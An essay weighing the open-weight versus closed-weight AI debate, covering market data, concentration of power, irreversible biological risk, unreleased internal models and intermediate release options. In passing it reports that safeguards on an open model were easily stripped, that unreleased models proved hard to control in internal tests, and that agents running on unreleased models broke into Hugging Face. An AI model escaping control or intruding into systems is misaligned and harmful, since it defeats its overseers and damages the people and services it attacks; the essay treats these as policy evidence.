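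Anthropic has never published a model's weights, and it charges more than its competitors. Vercel, which signed the letter, runs a gateway that connects companies' software to many developers' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected 65 percent of July's spending on the gateway for 30 percent of the tokens. Anthropic therefore has more to lose from a cheap substitute than most developers do. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his goal.

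David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Amodei replied in August that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or training costs (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden itself, such as a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months. OpenAI endorsed a version without the tests. Anthropic's support for the stricter version is some evidence against Sacks's accusation. But an exemption for small companies does not help Meta or Moonshot, whose open models compete most directly with Claude.

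OpenAI's change of mind is also hard to interpret. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke warmly about access the day before the letter came out but did not directly oppose a ban. Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

### The argument from concentration

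Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If they keep the weights, they set the price, decide who may use the model and for what, and can withdraw it at any time. Businesses and governments that have built products and services on the model then have little choice but to accept new terms. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) extends this worry to science, arguing that the same companies would decide which research is allowed at the frontier.

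The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 showed how suddenly access can end, although a government ordered that shutdown. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the shutdown helped prompt Britain to study how losing American models would affect its economy and security. Amodei accepts part of the argument too. He thinks AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running strong models takes so much compute.

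The market data support only some of this. The table compares two services that offer models from many developers. The last column divides the average price of a closed model's token by that of an open-weight model's:

price ratio = (closed spending ÷ closed tokens) ÷ (open spending ÷ open tokens)

| Service and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
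| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter | About 10 |

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports the August figures, and *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports the November ones. A year earlier, open-weight models had handled only 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

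Customers of these services can easily switch models. Changing models on Vercel takes one line of code, and in July three quarters of its larger customers moved at least a tenth of their use to other models. The average price on OpenRouter fell 84 percent, from $0.88 per million tokens in January to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes 33 percent of this fall to reuse of stored input, 28 percent to the move to cheaper open-weight models, and only about 3 percent to lower launch prices for new models.

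Open weights have therefore saved customers money mainly by giving them cheaper alternatives. There is less evidence that they have forced the leading closed developers to lower their prices. On Vercel, Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's between June and July, partly because customers started using Fable 5 again. The four largest frontier developers still received 89 percent of spending there. Kahn also relays a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025.

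The market for AI models seems to have split in two. Companies compete for routine work, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. For the hardest work, customers still pay a few companies high prices. Those prices don't prove that the companies have too much power, since their models may be better, but customers who need the best models have few companies to choose from.

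All these numbers are rough. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every measurement of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". He reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, serves over 40 trillion tokens a day to customised models. That is about 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's total for the last full week of November. The table also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines.

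### The argument from irreversible risk

The case for caution also starts from a trend, which is that open-weight models match closed ones within months, including in dangerous abilities. Their safeguards are easy to remove, as Anthropic found with GLM-5.3. Nobody can recall weights once they are out, so a mistaken release is permanent, and each release of a strong model risks one.

Suppose that each such release had a 1 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, independently of the others. After 20 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

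1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent

The 1 percent is invented. Nobody knows the real figure, which could be far lower for today's models. The calculation only shows why a risk that looks acceptable for one release may be unacceptable as a general policy.

Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. The letter answers this kind of worry by arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, but it makes that case only for cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes install a fix within hours. A better model might help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions.

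The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix and most users want to install it. But if researchers find that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen, the people who want that advice will keep the old copy. The comparison holds up better for research, because outsiders can study open weights in ways that no hosted service allows. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

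Concentrated power can also become permanent, so irreversibility does not automatically favour closed weights. Amodei's greatest fear is a government that uses AI to make itself unbeatable, and a company that controlled the best models might become too important for any government to restrain. The risks differ in how much warning people would get. A company's growing power shows up in prices, contracts and lawsuits over several years, which gives voters and courts time to respond, whereas a pandemic could follow from a single release of model weights. This difference supports special caution about a small number of dangerous abilities, and much less caution about a model that is merely very capable.

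#### Where the two sides part

Both sides oppose a ban, agree that nobody can take back published weights, and want specific laws against improper distillation. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders, a question nobody can settle for every field at once. They also disagree about who has to prove what. The letter would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test capable models before release.

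Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible if people can repair the damage, but for a man-made pandemic it would mean waiting until the disaster had happened. However, nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so a regulator who demanded such proof would never approve one.

Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails its test. If it couldn't be published, the test would affect open and closed models differently, because a hosted model could pass with the help of filters that a published one would lack. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) adds in its headline that the company wants to ban "everything that makes them good", and this difference is the best reason to take that objection seriously. The charge is still exaggerated, because Amodei would exempt less capable models, and a test that measures danger should be harder for a more dangerous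 model to pass.

### Do open weights spread power?

Open weights spread the ability to use a model much more than the ability to make the next one. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and often several compete to serve the same model. If one raises its prices, customers can move to another without changing models. But anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model must still own or rent a lot of chips. Open weights therefore move some power from the companies that train models to the companies that own data centres, several of which signed the letter.

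Users also depend on whoever trains the next version, usually a Chinese company. 凤凰网 reports that seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese. Together they handled 83 percent of open-weight tokens over the year and 87 percent in the last eight weeks. DeepSeek alone handled 46 percent. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of all OpenRouter tokens by late November, so Chinese models handled roughly two thirds of the total.

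This is a weaker kind of dependence than relying on a hosted model, because a downloaded copy keeps working. But customers switch to new models quickly. On Vercel's gateway, 81 percent of July's tokens went to models that it had not offered six months earlier. If China stopped publishing models, foreign users might notice the effects within half a year.

They would have some alternatives. Amazon (2026) published its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and compared it with others, including Mistral's Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

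| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's private programming tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 85.3 |

Ergo is close to the best Chinese model on three of the four tests. The exception is science, where every open-weight model is far behind Claude. Amazon ran most of the tests and wrote the tasks in the last row, the only one where Ergo beats Kimi. Amazon also ranks Ergo first among open-weight models on another programming test, FrontierSWE. The European model and Meta's are well behind Ergo and Kimi. A buyer who refuses to use Chinese models could still get a strong open-weight model, but would depend heavily on one American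 company.

Amazon has its own reason to publish Ergo, since a free model that runs best in Amazon's data centres brings it customers. Paul's *Amazon launches Ergo* (2026) reports that the licence lets people modify the model and build commercial products on it if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy. But Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily people could run it elsewhere at first. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed Ergo with 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week, half as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 1 percent of the total.

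Ergo also does not refute the first step of the concentration argument. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, released a new open-weight model near the frontier, but it could keep the next one private.

### Models that never leave the company

In November the debate turned to unreleased models, which neither side's proposals had dealt with. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the company, and some want to stop training new ones.

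Keeping a model private prevents outsiders from misusing or distilling it, unless someone steals it, but the company can still use it. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff relied heavily on Mythos 5 and on an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and that it had no plans to release Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions, and it was modestly better than Mythos 5. A much stronger private model could speed up its owner's research, including work on its successor, while everyone else was limited to older models.

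Secrecy can reduce misuse and concentrate power at the same time. Customers share in the benefits of a hosted model, and outsiders can test it and complain about the price, but nobody outside the company can do this with an unreleased model. The letter warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which applies even more strongly to unreleased ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so a model can harm the public even if no customer has used it.

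Amodei asks for tests before release, which would not cover a model that its developer never releases. His own warning about a model trained in secret for the Chinese army is the strongest argument for closing this gap. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Testing models before heavy internal use would address the gap, though testers would need access to some of a company's most closely guarded secrets.

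The need for revenue limits how long companies can keep their best models private. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A company that sold nothing new would soon struggle to pay for its data centres. But it could sell results, such as drug designs or finished software, without selling access to the model. Mills similarly describes companies keeping frontier models to themselves and offering products based on them for science and business. That would solve the revenue problem but concentrate power further, since the company would compete with its own customers.

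### Positions between open and closed

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first and to everyone later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, doubted that it helped, because others could easily build the same thing. The same objection applies today when competitors are only months behind. A delay helps mainly when defenders can use the time to fix known flaws.

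Vetted access has no fixed end date. OpenAI was already running a programme for approved security users in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September the company decided to offer its Astra model widely but to give the strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers at first. Vetting users can be much safer than publishing the weights, but it also gives the company the power that Konwinski objects to, because the company chooses whom to trust. Published criteria and a right of appeal to someone independent would reduce that power without giving criminals access.

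Public or shared compute addresses the cost of training, the starting point of the concentration argument. The letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) goes further, proposing that mid-sized economies, mainly in Europe, combine their data centres to train frontier models together. It argues that the computing power they have or could soon get would probably be enough for the next few years, but that keeping up after that would take much more investment. Britain's current plans show the difficulty. Kahn puts them at £1.1 billion for AI hardware and £500 million for a fund to support domestic AI, while Hyperdimensional writes of single American data centres costing $100 billion.

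The members of a shared project could all hold the weights without publishing them, so no single company or country could cut the others off. Both sides of the July dispute overlook this advantage. More copies would mean more places to steal the weights from, so each member would need strong security. But giving twenty governments a copy each would spread power a good deal, with far less risk of misuse than a public download.

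Another option is a threshold above which weights stay closed. If the threshold depends on general ability, it will become stricter in effect each year. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued while open models stayed at a fixed limit, closed models could complete tasks about 20 times as long after two years. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by pgasawa, makes the same point without the numbers: weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave power just as concentrated.

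A threshold for particular dangerous abilities would be much less restrictive. A developer could publish a model that was excellent at programming, law and mathematics as long as it gave no serious help with biological weapons, even after someone retrained it for that purpose. Filtering the training data might make such models possible, but it would be less effective against hacking, where extra time for defenders may be the most that anyone can get.

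Any threshold that applied only to American and European developers would leave Chinese developers with the strongest open-weight models and make everyone more dependent on those models. Sacks makes a similar objection to new regulation in general, and Amodei concedes that testing has to be global to work. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. That is a reason to start with biology, where agreement seems most likely, a mistake could do the most harm, and a limit would keep the fewest useful models from the public.
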